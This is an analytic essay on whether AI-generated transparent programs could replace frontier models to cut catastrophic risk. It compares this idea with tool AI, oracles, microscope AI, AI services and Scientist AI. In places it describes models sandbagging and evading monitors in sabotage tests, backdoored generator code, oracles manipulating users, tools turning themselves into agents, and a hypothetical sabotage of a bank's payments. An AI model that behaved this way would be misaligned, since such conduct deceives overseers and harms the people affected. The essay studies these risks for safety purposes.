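# Whether deploying AI-generated transparent artifacts instead of frontier models reduces catastrophic risk

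## The proposal and the risks it is meant to reduce

One proposal in AI safety is to deploy transparent artifacts instead of frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models of their time and in practice large neural networks. People would use a frontier model to write something simpler, such as a program, a set of rules or a formula, and then use that to make decisions without the model. Supporters expect this to lower the risk of catastrophe because a person can read a short program but not the billions of numerical weights in a neural network. Some companies already work this way in places, for everyday engineering reasons.

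### A scheduling rule at Google

A program called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs processor capacity (CPU) and memory. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs even if half its CPU is idle, and engineers call this idle capacity a stranded resource. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes how a system built on Google's Gemini models wrote a better rule for choosing a machine for each job.

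The system, also called AlphaEvolve, works by repeated trial. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate program. AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs from a database into prompts, and the language models propose changes. It then compiles and scores the results and keeps the best for later rounds. For the scheduling problem, the starting program was the rule Google already used, and the evaluator was a simulator of the data centres using historical records of workloads and capacity.

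The rule that came out is seven lines long. For each candidate machine it computes two fractions: *c*, the share of the machine's free CPU that the job would take, and *m*, the same share for memory. The machine's score is then

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score, alongside other objectives. School algebra is enough to see what this does. The terms *c* and *m* favour machines on which the job would use little of the free capacity. The two ratios add up to 2 when *c* equals *m* and to more than 2 otherwise, so the rule marks down any machine where the job would use up one resource much faster than the other. Suppose a job would take half the free CPU and half the free memory on one machine, which gives a score of −3. On another machine it would take a tenth of the free CPU and half the free memory, for a score of −5.8. The rule prefers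 the machine with less CPU to spare, because the other would drift towards exhausted memory and idle processors. A reader can find a weak spot too: a job that requested no CPU at all would make the code divide by zero, so something upstream has to exclude such jobs.

Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, found that it beat the old one, and installed it across the fleet. Later measurements matched the simulator's results. According to Google DeepMind's own announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's fleet-wide computing resources and had run in production for over a year by May 2025.

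The team had considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network by trial and reward to choose the machines. Novikov and colleagues report that the code performed better, so Google did not have to give up performance for readability in this case. They also wanted a system that engineers could easily interpret, debug, predict and deploy, qualities they call essential for infrastructure this important.

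The setting was favorable, though, because a simulator could score every candidate automatically. Google DeepMind presents the method as suited to problems whose solutions are algorithms that a machine can verify. The rule also ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule would waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it. Borg would have provided the same protection if an unreadable neural network had done the ranking.

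Compiler engineers divide the work in a similar way. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, describes a system called Code-Transform, in which the model writes a script that engineers can read and debug, and the script rewrites the source code. The survey rates this as perhaps the most robust way to use an unreliable model in compilers, where small errors break programs.

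### From one program to a general proposal

The safety researcher Joar Skalse had made the general case two years before the AlphaEvolve paper. Skalse (2023), in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, starts from the difference between a proof and a chess move. Anyone with the training can check a proof without trusting the mathematician who found it. To rely on a chess move, one has to trust the player or be good at chess oneself. Much of what people want from AI is like the chess move, and Skalse lists the usual grounds for relying on it: somebody checks each output, or examines the network, or has reason to trust the training process. In all of these the chain runs

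training → neural network → output

and Skalse proposes to lengthen it:

training → neural network → readable program → output

If people examine the program and find it sound, they can rely on its outputs without checking each one and, in principle, without trusting the network that wrote it.

His example is medical advice. Developers can train a chatbot not to recommend homeopathy and test it on thousands of prompts, but they cannot try every prompt. If the model instead writes an expert system, a program that reaches its conclusions by explicit rules, a reviewer might be able to establish that no input leads the program to recommend homeopathy. The program has to solve the problem in a way that people can follow, but it does not have to copy the model's inner workings.

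Expert systems are an old technology, and readers of the post doubted that they could compete. Skalse replied that their main problem had been the labour needed to build them. IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, took a large team of experts four years of intense work, whereas many language models running together might do a thousand subjective years of work in a weekend. He would accept some loss of performance in return for transparency. He also conceded that in practice the network must be "reasonably aligned", at least enough to write code without backdoors that the reviewers would miss, which weakens the comparison with proofs. He expects this to be much easier than aligning an autonomous agent, because writing software is a short task that requires no lasting goals.

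*Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) turns the idea into a method for building AI. Ordinary training adjusts all of a network's weights after each error, producing a mass of numbers. In this method, a language model corrects the system by editing its source code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that programmers review before merging. Each change leaves a record, so reviewers can later trace when and why a behaviour entered the system. Where plain code proves too hard, the method allows small neural networks with narrow jobs, such as detecting a petal in a picture. Segerie and Gédéon tried the method on a small image-recognition prototype.

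Segerie and Gédéon's safety plan confines the powerful coding model to the laboratory, where it takes in a description of a problem and returns a code change. Other models and human auditors review the code, automated tests and simulations check its behavior, and only the audited program leaves the laboratory. Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge that the plan needs a multinational agreement to keep powerful models in the laboratory, and they think the world is not moving toward one. The plan also assumes that the coding model is not engaged in deep deception, a concern they think people overrate. They consider their case for feasibility stronger than their case for safety.

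In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a related but stricter plan, which would replace the trained network with conventional code that a computer can formally verify. Their reason is that neural networks are better than other methods at learning but have no special advantage at running an algorithm once training has found it. Segerie and Gédéon require only that people can read the code, and they expect readable code to be orders of magnitude easier to produce than a proof about it.

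### Agency, opacity and catastrophe

All these schemes separate the work done before a system is deployed from the work done after. At design time, a frontier model (the generator) writes and tests the artifact. At run time, the deployed system takes inputs and produces decisions or actions. Under purely design-time use, the generator plays no part at run time. For example, Borg uses the seven-line rule to rank machines, without calling a Gemini model.

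A transparent artifact is a program, rule set, formula or small statistical model whose workings a competent person can read and follow. A black box is a system whose outputs people can observe but cannot explain by reading its structure. Source code is not always transparent, since a million tangled lines may be impossible for anyone to follow, and a neural network can be transparent if it is built to be readable. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) reports small networks in which an AI agent set every weight directly, without training, so that people could follow the computation. The paper also notes that the constrained form of inherently interpretable models often makes them less accurate on hard problems.

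Agency is harder to define. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. Intelligence includes knowledge and the ability to reason with it, goal-directedness is the pursuit of outcomes, and affordances are the actions a system can take to affect the world. The paper's example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but has no affordances.

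Under this definition, the proposal separates the components of agency. The generator keeps its intelligence but loses most of its affordances, since it can only hand over code. Those affordances go to the artifact, which has very little intelligence. Google's rule, for example, affects an enormous fleet of computers but has no model of the world and makes no plans. The separation is incomplete on the generator's side. As Bengio and colleagues point out, even an AI confined to a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, can act on the world through the people who operate it.

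Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large and hard-to-reverse harm. It can come from loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends that people did not choose and people can no longer stop them. It can also come from misuse, in which people use capable AI to cause destruction, or from accidents, in which a system fails, or does literally what its designers asked for, in a place where failure is ruinous. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on loss of control because it could lead to human extinction. A data-centre scheduler poses no such danger, so its success is little evidence that the proposal would reduce catastrophic risk. To do that, the proposal would have to work where a frontier model could otherwise do enormous damage.

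Opacity has become a more pressing problem as models have improved. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) notes that most attempts to explain language models reverse-engineer the finished network with outside tools. Developers have also relied on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

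The model was instructed to evade monitoring in most of those tests, and OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. OpenAI also considers Astra the better aligned of the two models: in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often. The company still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry more about the precedent Astra sets. Astra uses a looped design, which runs computation through the same layers repeatedly, and they fear that competitors will extend it until people cannot follow any of a model's reasoning.

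A transparent artifact would avoid this problem at run time because it consists only of code, with no hidden reasoning to monitor. The problem remains at design time, and may matter more there, because people would be trusting code written by a model that can keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning.

### The argument in six premises

The supporters' case becomes easier to test when its parts stand separately. It needs roughly these premises:

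1. **Restriction:** using a frontier model only at design time limits its agency.
2. **Inspection:** people who examine an artifact can tell what it will do.
3. **Independent checking:** people can check an artifact against a specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do, without trusting the generator.
4. **Bounded effects:** an artifact that passes the checks stays within known limits once it is in use.
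5. **Coverage:** artifacts can perform enough of the important tasks.
6. **Adoption:** the organisations that deploy AI will choose artifacts over black boxes.

If all six conditions hold, replacing frontier models with transparent artifacts reduces catastrophic risk by a worthwhile amount. The scheduling rule satisfies the conditions about as well as anything could, so it is a poor guide to harder cases.

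Inspecting an artifact and independently checking it provide different information. A reader can see from Google's formula that it rewards balanced use of CPU and memory, but it took simulation and measurement to show that the rule would recover 0.7% of the fleet's capacity. A program can also pass a thousand tests without anyone understanding it.

The proposal depends heavily on independent checking, because nobody can vouch for the generator. The clearest example is generate-and-check in program verification, where a language model proposes a formal object, such as a proof step, and an external verifier accepts or rejects it. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) explains that this approach is appealing because the argument for correctness does not depend on the language model. The paper adds that many important questions about programs cannot be checked this way, because a suitable verifier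 may be too difficult to design or the evidence may be hard to state formally, as when an analyst wants to know whether an external piece of software is safe. Where checking falls short, Skalse's concession applies and reviewers still have to trust the generator in part.

If coverage or adoption turns out to be low, the method may still be sound, but its effect will be small. It would be worse for checking to fail after wide adoption, because many organisations would then be running code they wrongly believed to be safe.

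### Where the remaining risk would sit

Even a successful programme would leave some catastrophic risk in place. Some would come from the generator, which has to be a very capable model and interacts with people and test systems during design. The deployed artifacts could also be dangerous. Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge that a powerful system, however readable, remains dangerous if its code leaks to people who would misuse it. An artifact that is harmless in itself can still speed up frontier development. Novikov and colleagues report that another AlphaEvolve rule sped up a component of Gemini's training by 23% and cut total training time by 1%. Risk would also remain because developers would keep using frontier models for tasks no artifact can do, and some would deploy black boxes whatever the alternatives.

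A rough formula shows how these parts combine. Let *R* be the risk if everyone deployed frontier models directly. Let *a* be the share of that risk that belongs to developers who adopt the proposal, and *s* the share of the adopters' risk that lies in tasks which artifacts can take over. Write *G* for the added risk from the generator's design work and *A* for the risk from the artifacts. The risk that remains is

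*G* + *A* + *a*(1 − *s*)*R* + (1 − *a*)*R*

which is smaller than *R* only if *G* + *A* is smaller than *asR*. With *a* and *s* both at one half, the proposal removes a quarter of the original risk at most, before anyone subtracts *G* and *A*. Nobody has sound estimates for these quantities, and real risks would not add up so neatly. Still, the formula guards against one mistake, which is to measure coverage by counting tasks. A developer could hand ninety tasks in a hundred to readable programs and barely change the risk, if the danger sits in the other ten.

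## Comparison with tool AI, oracles, microscope AI and AI services

Long before language models could write good programs, AI safety researchers were looking for ways to use a powerful model without letting it act. Their proposals differ in what people get from the model, which may be a recommended plan, an answer, knowledge they extract from it, or a finished system. This determines what people can check and how often they have to check it. In several of these proposals, the opaque model also stays in use and processes each case anew, whereas a transparent artifact replaces it.

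### Tool AI

The best-known case for tool AI came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and a reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky complained that the institute took for granted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an agent that maximises a utility function. AGI means AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and a utility function is a numerical score for how good each state of the world is.

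Ordinary software does not work like that, he argued. Google Maps scores several routes on factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. No score inside the program goes up when the driver follows the route, so nothing in it favours tricking the driver.

Karnofsky's definition has two steps, and tools and agents share the first. Both calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given an existing data set *D*. They differ in what happens next:

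tool: calculate *A* → show *A*, its likely effects and the other high-scoring options

agent: calculate *A* → execute *A*

If programmers can separate a program's calculation from what it does with the result, they can choose whether to build a version that acts on the result or one that only reports it. Karnofsky thought this separation was possible for nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson spoke its answers when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score beside each.

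One objection was that good scoring may require more data, and that collecting data is a way of acting. Karnofsky replied that a tool treats its data, *D*, as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can report what it would collect and why, and people can stop reviewing particular steps once experience has shown them to be safe. Others expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites itself and so becomes an agent. Karnofsky answered that programmers could put a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool.

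Most of the difficulty is in how the tool would "calculate". Karnofsky had sketched a tool in pseudocode during a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and funder of AI safety research. The code predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it and reports the action with the highest score. Tallinn objected that the prediction step conveniently hid the details. Prediction is simple for a road route, and the driver can judge the result by looking at a map. But a plan to rebuild a country's electricity grid would need something like a frontier model to make the prediction and to write the summary that people read. They would see a clear description of the plan but not the computation that picked it.

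A commenter on the repost raised a subtler problem with the prediction step. Suppose a hospital asks a tool to rank plans for its emergency department. The tool could predict what happens if the staff carry out a plan, or what happens if the plan appears on the screen. The second prediction includes how the staff will react to the wording, so a plan can rank first because it frightens or flatters them. This can happen even if nobody programs the tool to manipulate, as long as its predictions count the display as one of the causes of the outcome.

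Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had argued earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what to learn and choose one answer from an immense number of possible answers. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed back to existing software such as Google Maps. Google Maps does show that a program can search extensively without having aims beyond the search, but it is weaker evidence about systems that model the people reading their output, which Google Maps doesn't need to do.

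At design time the generator is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it displays a program and people decide what to do with it. The program itself is not, since Borg acts on the scheduling rule's scores without an engineer checking the choice. Karnofsky relied on a person to consider each recommendation, whereas the artifact proposal relies on one much more thorough review of the program beforehand. That is a good trade when decisions come too quickly or matter too little for anyone to review. It is a poor one when a case arises that the reviewers did not foresee, because no one is there to reject the program's output, as a driver who sees a flooded road can ignore the map.

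### The plan that gives the tool more power

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to the idea of tool AI in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). Suppose somebody asks a tool for the best realistic plan to reach a goal using the resources they control, such as energy, money and influence. The best plans use those resources most effectively, and the resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the person owns. So for almost any goal, an excellent plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the plan gets better as the AI gets smarter.

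Armstrong suggests that a complicated plan might, without making this explicit, turn the tool into an agent as a side effect or copy its software into an agent's design. It might only lead people to consult the tool often and always do what it recommends. He uses the word "want" loosely in his title, since his argument depends only on such plans scoring highest.

Readers disputed whether the argument applies to a tool given a limited task. One argued that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would be disobeying if it created other agents to carry on, just as Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the tool but not the plan, so the tool can suggest a plan that turns it into an agent and then stop as instructed. Another reader asked at what point a tool becomes an agent, given that today's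 tools have not. The defence conceded that a toy example is easy to build and that the real question is how far it generalises.

Armstrong's argument fails for the scheduling rule, which is a bounded program. The argument assumes that the AI's goal lies in the outside world and that its possible plans include changes to its own position. Neither assumption holds here. The search covered only functions that take some facts about a job and a machine and return a number. No such function can put Gemini in charge of anything, and the simulator's scoring would not reward an attempt to do so.

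It fails because the program is restricted, not because the request was finite. "Write the software that will run our power grid as cheaply as possible" is also a finite request, and the best program might well include a line that sends difficult cases to the frontier model. That would be Armstrong's mildest scenario, the tool that people consult often. But a program needs an explicit connection to call an outside model, so reviewers can search for one and forbid it, an advantage that readers of a long plan lack. Running the program on a computer without network access would enforce the ban.

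An organisation might also become dependent on the generator gradually, going back to it for each repair and revision until nobody on the staff could maintain the software without it. Every program could pass its review while the generator gained influence over the software as a whole, as in Armstrong's scenario of constant consultation. A reviewer would have to look at the organisation to notice this dependence, because no search of the code would reveal it.

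### Oracles and the trouble with answers

An oracle is an AI confined to answering questions. Karnofsky distinguished it from his tool AI, which was supposed to have no utility function. In his reading of the literature, including a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on controlling oracles, an oracle was an agent trapped in a box, with its own utility function. On another interpretation, its designers give it a utility function that makes it aim to answer helpfully. Karnofsky thought this would be roughly as hard as making any other AI friendly. The difference between a tool and an oracle matters less in practice, because a frontier model that answers questions can cause the same trouble whichever name people give it.

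Manipulation is the most familiar danger. Drexler (2019) gives a precise account of it in *Reframing Superintelligence*, where he distinguishes advice optimised for good results from advice optimised for good results given that the client takes it.

The difference shows up in a little algebra. Let *p* be the probability that a client follows a piece of advice, *V* the value of the outcome if the client does, and *V*₀ the value if the client ignores it. An oracle optimised for results picks the advice with the highest value of

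*pV* + (1 − *p*)*V*₀

Suppose *V*₀ is zero. A frank report on an excellent treatment has *V* = 10, but only half the patients accept the treatment, so the report scores 5. A glowing report on a mediocre treatment has *V* = 7, but nine in ten patients accept, so it scores higher, at 6.3. An oracle optimised for results conditional on acceptance compares only the two values of *V* and recommends the better treatment. In Drexler's words, it has "no value in manipulating clients' choices", because the probability of acceptance, *p*, doesn't affect its score.

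This is also an answer to the puzzle about Karnofsky's prediction step, since developers following it would predict what happens if people carry out the plan, excluding the effect of displaying it. Developers still have to get that objective into a neural network, and if they train it on users' ratings, they may inadvertently reward persuasiveness again. Drexler himself expects competition between developers to favour appealing advice over good advice. The client also still depends on the oracle's estimates of costs and risks, which may be wrong even if the oracle has no incentive to distort them.

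Forecasts raise a different problem, because publishing one can change the outcome. Suppose a regulator asks an oracle what share of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings this month, and then publishes the answer. If the oracle forecasts a share *x*, the customers read it and some share *f*(*x*) of them withdraw. The forecast is correct when

*x* = *f*(*x*)

and this equation can have more than one solution. A forecast of 3% might leave everyone calm, so that 3% withdraw. A forecast of 90% might cause a panic, so that 90% withdraw. Both are accurate. An oracle rewarded for accuracy has no reason to prefer the harmless one, and it may do better with the panic if panics are easier to predict to the last percentage point.

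Armstrong later worked on oracle designs meant to avoid this. In his counterfactual oracle, a random device sometimes hides the answer from everybody, and the system is scored against the true outcome only on those occasions. Its best strategy is to give the answer that would be right if nobody saw it. In the bank example, that is the number the regulator wants. The design is less useful for predicting what will happen if people follow the oracle's advice, because the oracle is never scored on answers that people read. Another of Armstrong's designs limits the oracle to choosing from a short list of answers that people wrote in advance. A choice among eight answers carries only three bits of information, which leaves little room for persuasion, but people must already have thought of the right answer.

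A forecast from a readable program can still change the outcome it predicts. A simple formula for predicting bank withdrawals would cause a run if it gave a high number and people believed it. But the formula is fixed before anyone uses it, and a reviewer can see that it does not search for a self-fulfilling forecast. The review no longer provides that assurance if the owners keep refitting the formula to data that its own forecasts have influenced.

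The third problem with oracles is that nobody may be able to tell whether an answer is right. Skalse compares a superhuman plan for an economy to a chess move, which is hard to verify, more than to a proof, which can be checked. With an artifact, people examine one program instead of a stream of answers, and they can run it on thousands of cases before using it. They still need a way to recognise good results. Google had a simulator for its data centres, but an economic ministry has nothing comparable. A program for running the economy would therefore be about as hard to verify as an oracle's economic advice, even if people could understand every line of it.

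### Microscope AI

Chris Olah, who is known for studying the insides of neural networks, proposed using a model as a microscope instead of relying on its outputs. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), but cautioned that the post was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. Developers would train a network to predict some body of data, look inside it to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge in their own decisions. Olah used the example of Google Translate, which as an oracle or tool gives its user translations. Used as a microscope, it would give them the knowledge of language that the network must contain to translate.

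Transparent artifacts and microscope AI are both meant to get knowledge out of a network and into a form that people can use without it. To produce a transparent artifact, the network writes down a solution, and nobody needs to know how the network arrived at it. With microscope AI, people read the solution out of the network's weights, so they do not depend on the network's account of what it knows. That is an advantage if the network might be deceptive, but it takes far more work.

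Olah thought this work was possible and compared it to running a compiler in reverse, turning a network back into code that people can understand. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Part of his evidence was that better image-recognition networks tended to have clearer internal concepts. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He guessed that this trend would continue up to about human level, after which the concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien. If he was right, microscope AI would be least effective for learning things that people don't already know.

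Hubinger gives his own assessment in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). In his version, developers also use their instruments to make sure that the network only predicts and does not optimise, which would mean searching for ways to reach some objective. He doubts that anyone can make this distinction cleanly, because a good model of the world should be able to predict the best action for a certain person in a certain situation, and that probably requires some kind of search. Even if the distinction exists in theory, a network might begin to optimise, and to deceive, before the instruments could detect it. He also cites an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that deceptive optimisation could appear in the limit of perfect prediction, though he considers it very much an open question whether this would happen in practice.

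Hubinger argues that a microscope might be useful where people make a few important decisions, as a chief executive or research director does, because keeping a person in charge of them costs little. He says it would not help with fine motor control, or with decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them would cost too much. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and mostly agreed with an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen on why agents would win.

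Hubinger mentions that people might get round this by using what they learn to build other, safer systems for those tasks. A transparent artifact could be such a system. For example, no company could hire people to choose a machine for every job in its data centres, but a rule that people understand can do it. The two proposals could therefore work in sequence, with researchers extracting knowledge from a network and programmers turning it into code.

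Lisa Schut and colleagues tested the first half of that sequence in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), using AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that were absent from human games and that they could teach to another network, then used them to select chess positions. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then did better on new positions of the same kind.

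Four players are too few to measure how well such teaching works, and some of the gain may have come from practice. Still, these were among the strongest players in the world, in a game people have studied for centuries, so a network evidently can hold knowledge that experts lack but can learn. The result is less encouraging for artifacts, because the grandmasters learned from examples and nobody had to write the concepts as rules a computer could follow. Some of what people can learn from a network may never fit into a short program.

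### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is the older proposal closest to deploying artifacts. He pictured general intelligence as a growing collection of services, each with its own task, instead of the single powerful agent most researchers had pictured. One of the services would be developing new services. An agent could be one of the products, but progress would not depend on it.

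Drexler's argument relies heavily on separating development from application. A development system builds and tests a product, and the product then performs its task without redesigning itself. Drexler gives several practical reasons to prefer this arrangement. A translation service doesn't need the machinery for designing AI systems. Developers can put far more data, time and computation into building a product than any single use of it would justify. People can also test a product thoroughly before release if it stays the same afterward.

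All of this applies equally to transparent artifacts, but Drexler does not require the product to be readable. His main example of a safe service is language translation, and he accepts a translator that is an opaque network with superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering. He expects it to be safe because its task is limited to taking in text, producing a translation and stopping. Drexler uses the term "functional transparency" for knowing what information and computing power a component receives, how developers produced it and where its messages go, even when people cannot read its inner workings.

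Functional transparency is possible for many more tasks than readable code is, but it proves less about the system. No readable program translates as well as a neural network, for example. But if somebody trained a neural translator to soften threats whenever one government was speaking, it would still take in text and give out text within its allotted computing power, and its boundaries would look normal. A reviewer who could read the translator's rules might find the fault before release.

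In his section on design services, Drexler describes how he would organise something more ambitious. A customer describes what they want in ordinary language, perhaps with sketches. One component turns this description into an informal concept, and another turns the concept into a technical specification, consulting the customer as the objectives become clearer. At the core, a generator proposes designs, simulators test them and a scoring system compares them with the specification. A library stores successful designs for later use. Products go into service only after screening and comparison with rival designs, and experience with them informs later designs.

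AlphaEvolve works much like the core of this system. Google's engineers decided for themselves what a good schedule is and expressed it in a form that a machine could score, and Drexler's plan adds this step to the system. He treats human oversight at this stage as part of the service, because the design has to satisfy the customer's wishes.

Drexler admits that such a system resembles the classic picture of a dangerous AI, since it models the world, makes plans and talks to people. He argues that no component has the task of improving itself or of maximising a score over future states of the world. He also argues that components that spent effort on anything besides their assigned tasks would be less efficient, so competition between designs would tend to eliminate them. The efficiency argument seems to be the weakest part of his defence. Selection removes waste that developers can measure,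 and a large network might contain a harmful behaviour that uses almost no compute until something triggers it.

He makes larger concessions about the services as a whole. They could help people with bad intentions, and groups of connected services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody designed. They could also provide the means to build the self-modifying agents he hopes to make unnecessary, which he grants could threaten human existence. Any generator good enough to write useful artifacts raises the same problem, because an owner who asks it for a readable scheduling rule can also ask it for an autonomous agent. Deploying artifacts limits only what the owner puts into service, and the owner can lift that limit at any time.

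Drexler also considers what to do if the only AI capable of development work is opaque and untrustworthy. He suggests having many such systems compete to produce the most compact "learning kernel", a small program that can be expanded by training into systems for a wide range of tasks. A kernel that must be as short as possible has no room for facts about geography, people or its own situation, and so, he argues, no room for a plot that depends on them. Short artifacts get some of the same protection, since seven lines of arithmetic, for example, are too short to contain a plan. But a kernel is meant to be expanded, and once developers have trained it on fresh data, they have a large network again and can infer little from the kernel's shortness about what that network has learned. If people deploy an artifact as written, it keeps whatever safety its size provides.

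Drexler's more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, restates his position for an age of language models. He describes intelligence as a resource rather than an entity, and compares a safe arrangement of AI systems to the way institutions run large projects. Several models propose competing plans, people choose among them with the help of AI critics, specialised systems carry out tasks with fixed budgets, and monitors report problems. He argues that this structure can produce reliable results even if no single component is trustworthy, because rival roles make collusion difficult. He also expects advanced models to write software together with proofs of its correctness, which would bring his AI services closer to the checked programs of Tegmark and Omohundro. He still lists dangers such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because it is being observed,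 but he regards them as engineering and governance problems rather than inevitable results of capability.

Some of the criticism is about how Drexler writes. In a comment on *how and why to read drexler on ai*, an essay by an admirer who concedes that the writing can be frustrating, one reader dismissed the recent series as "vague big metaphors" that explain no mechanisms. That is unfair to the 2019 report, which describes its design service quite specifically, but the newer essay does leave much of the detail to other articles.

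A more serious objection comes from how AI has developed since Drexler wrote. In 2019 he doubted that training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks would offer a compelling advantage, but developers then did something close to that. A single language model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions, and it can act as an agent when given a few extra tools. Drexler's forecast that people would build AI as separate services is therefore less well supported, although people do use general models in narrow roles. His proposal still stands as advice, but developers now have to choose separation deliberately, because it no longer follows from the technology. The case for transparent artifacts also depends on developers making a deliberate choice.

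### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose still using a powerful model, but one without goals. Their Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. When several theories fit the data, the estimate should reflect all of them, so that the system expresses uncertainty when the evidence is inconclusive. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop this kind of AI.

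The proposal's clearest difference from the transparent artifact appears when the Scientist AI serves as a guardrail. Another AI, perhaps an ordinary agent, proposes an action. The Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and the surrounding software blocks it if

P(harm | action, data) > *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold that people set. The opaque model takes part in every decision. It can therefore judge situations that no programmer foresaw, including ones that people can describe only in ordinary language, such as whether a message amounts to a threat. A short rule set would miss many of those.

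People have to trust the guardrail's probability estimates and choose the threshold *τ* carefully. Suppose *τ* is one in a million and an agent takes ten million actions a year, each with a probability of harm just below *τ*. Even if the estimates were perfectly accurate, the guardrail would let through about ten harmful actions a year. A rule that forbids a whole class of actions gives a stronger guarantee, if someone can define the class.

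Hubinger's doubt about microscope AI also applies here. A model that can estimate the effects of any action can help someone search for the action with the greatest effect, and a few lines of readable code would be enough to query the model repeatedly and carry out the top result. The combined system would be an agent by Karnofsky's definition, though neither part is one alone. Whether a Scientist AI stays harmless therefore depends on the software around it and who controls that software, as well as on whether its training succeeds.

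The proposals could also support each other. A Scientist AI might estimate how likely a new artifact is to fail, and reviewers could take this as one more reason to examine particular lines closely. The table shows how each proposal divides the work.

| Proposal | What leaves the model | Who acts on it | What people check | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | A recommended action, with its expected effects and alternatives | The person who asked | Each recommendation | The prediction behind the scores, if a neural network makes it |
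| Oracle | An answer or forecast | Whoever reads the answer | Each answer, where anyone can | The whole model, including why it chose that answer |
| Microscope AI | Knowledge that people read out of the network | People, or systems they build with that knowledge | The network's internals, and whether it only predicts | Whatever the instruments cannot interpret |
| AI services (CAIS) | A finished service with a fixed task | The service, within its task | Tests before release, and the service's inputs, resources and connections | Often the service itself, and the systems that developed it |
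| Scientist AI | A probability, for example that an action would cause harm | A person, or software that blocks the action | The accuracy of the probabilities, and the training method | The model, at every decision |
| Transparent artifact | A program, rule set, formula or small statistical model | The artifact, without the model | The artifact itself, once before release and again after each change | The generator, and its reasons for writing the artifact as it did |

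## Does restricting the model to design work limit its agency?

A frontier model that only writes programs can do less than the same model running a hospital or a power grid. This restriction limits the model's agency mainly by removing many of its affordances. It barely reduces the model's intelligence and does not directly change any goals it has.

### What the model loses

The biggest loss is the chance to react. At run time, an agent chooses each action after seeing everything that has happened so far. In symbols,

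*a*ₜ = *π*(*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₜ)

where *o*ₜ is what the agent observes at step *t*, *a*ₜ is what it does next, and *π* is the network's way of choosing. Under design-time use, the generator picks a program *f* before any of these observations exist, and the program then acts alone:

*a*ₜ = *f*(*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₜ)

The generator therefore has to foresee everything it would have responded to at run time. Suppose a model set out to sabotage a bank's payment system, and the bank's staff could make any of four countermoves at each of ten stages. A model acting at run time would need only ten responses, one for each countermove the staff actually made. A program that listed its responses in advance would have to cover about a million (4¹⁰) sequences of countermoves, and any reviewer would notice a list that long.

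But a program can calculate its responses as it needs them instead of listing them in advance. Chess programs do this, which lets them reply in more positions than anyone could write down. The generator loses its power to adapt only if the artifact has no general ability to plan.

Restricting the model to design work also limits the information it receives. It works from a specification and perhaps from old records, which don't show which patient has just arrived or which power line has just failed, and it may never be told whether anyone installed its program.

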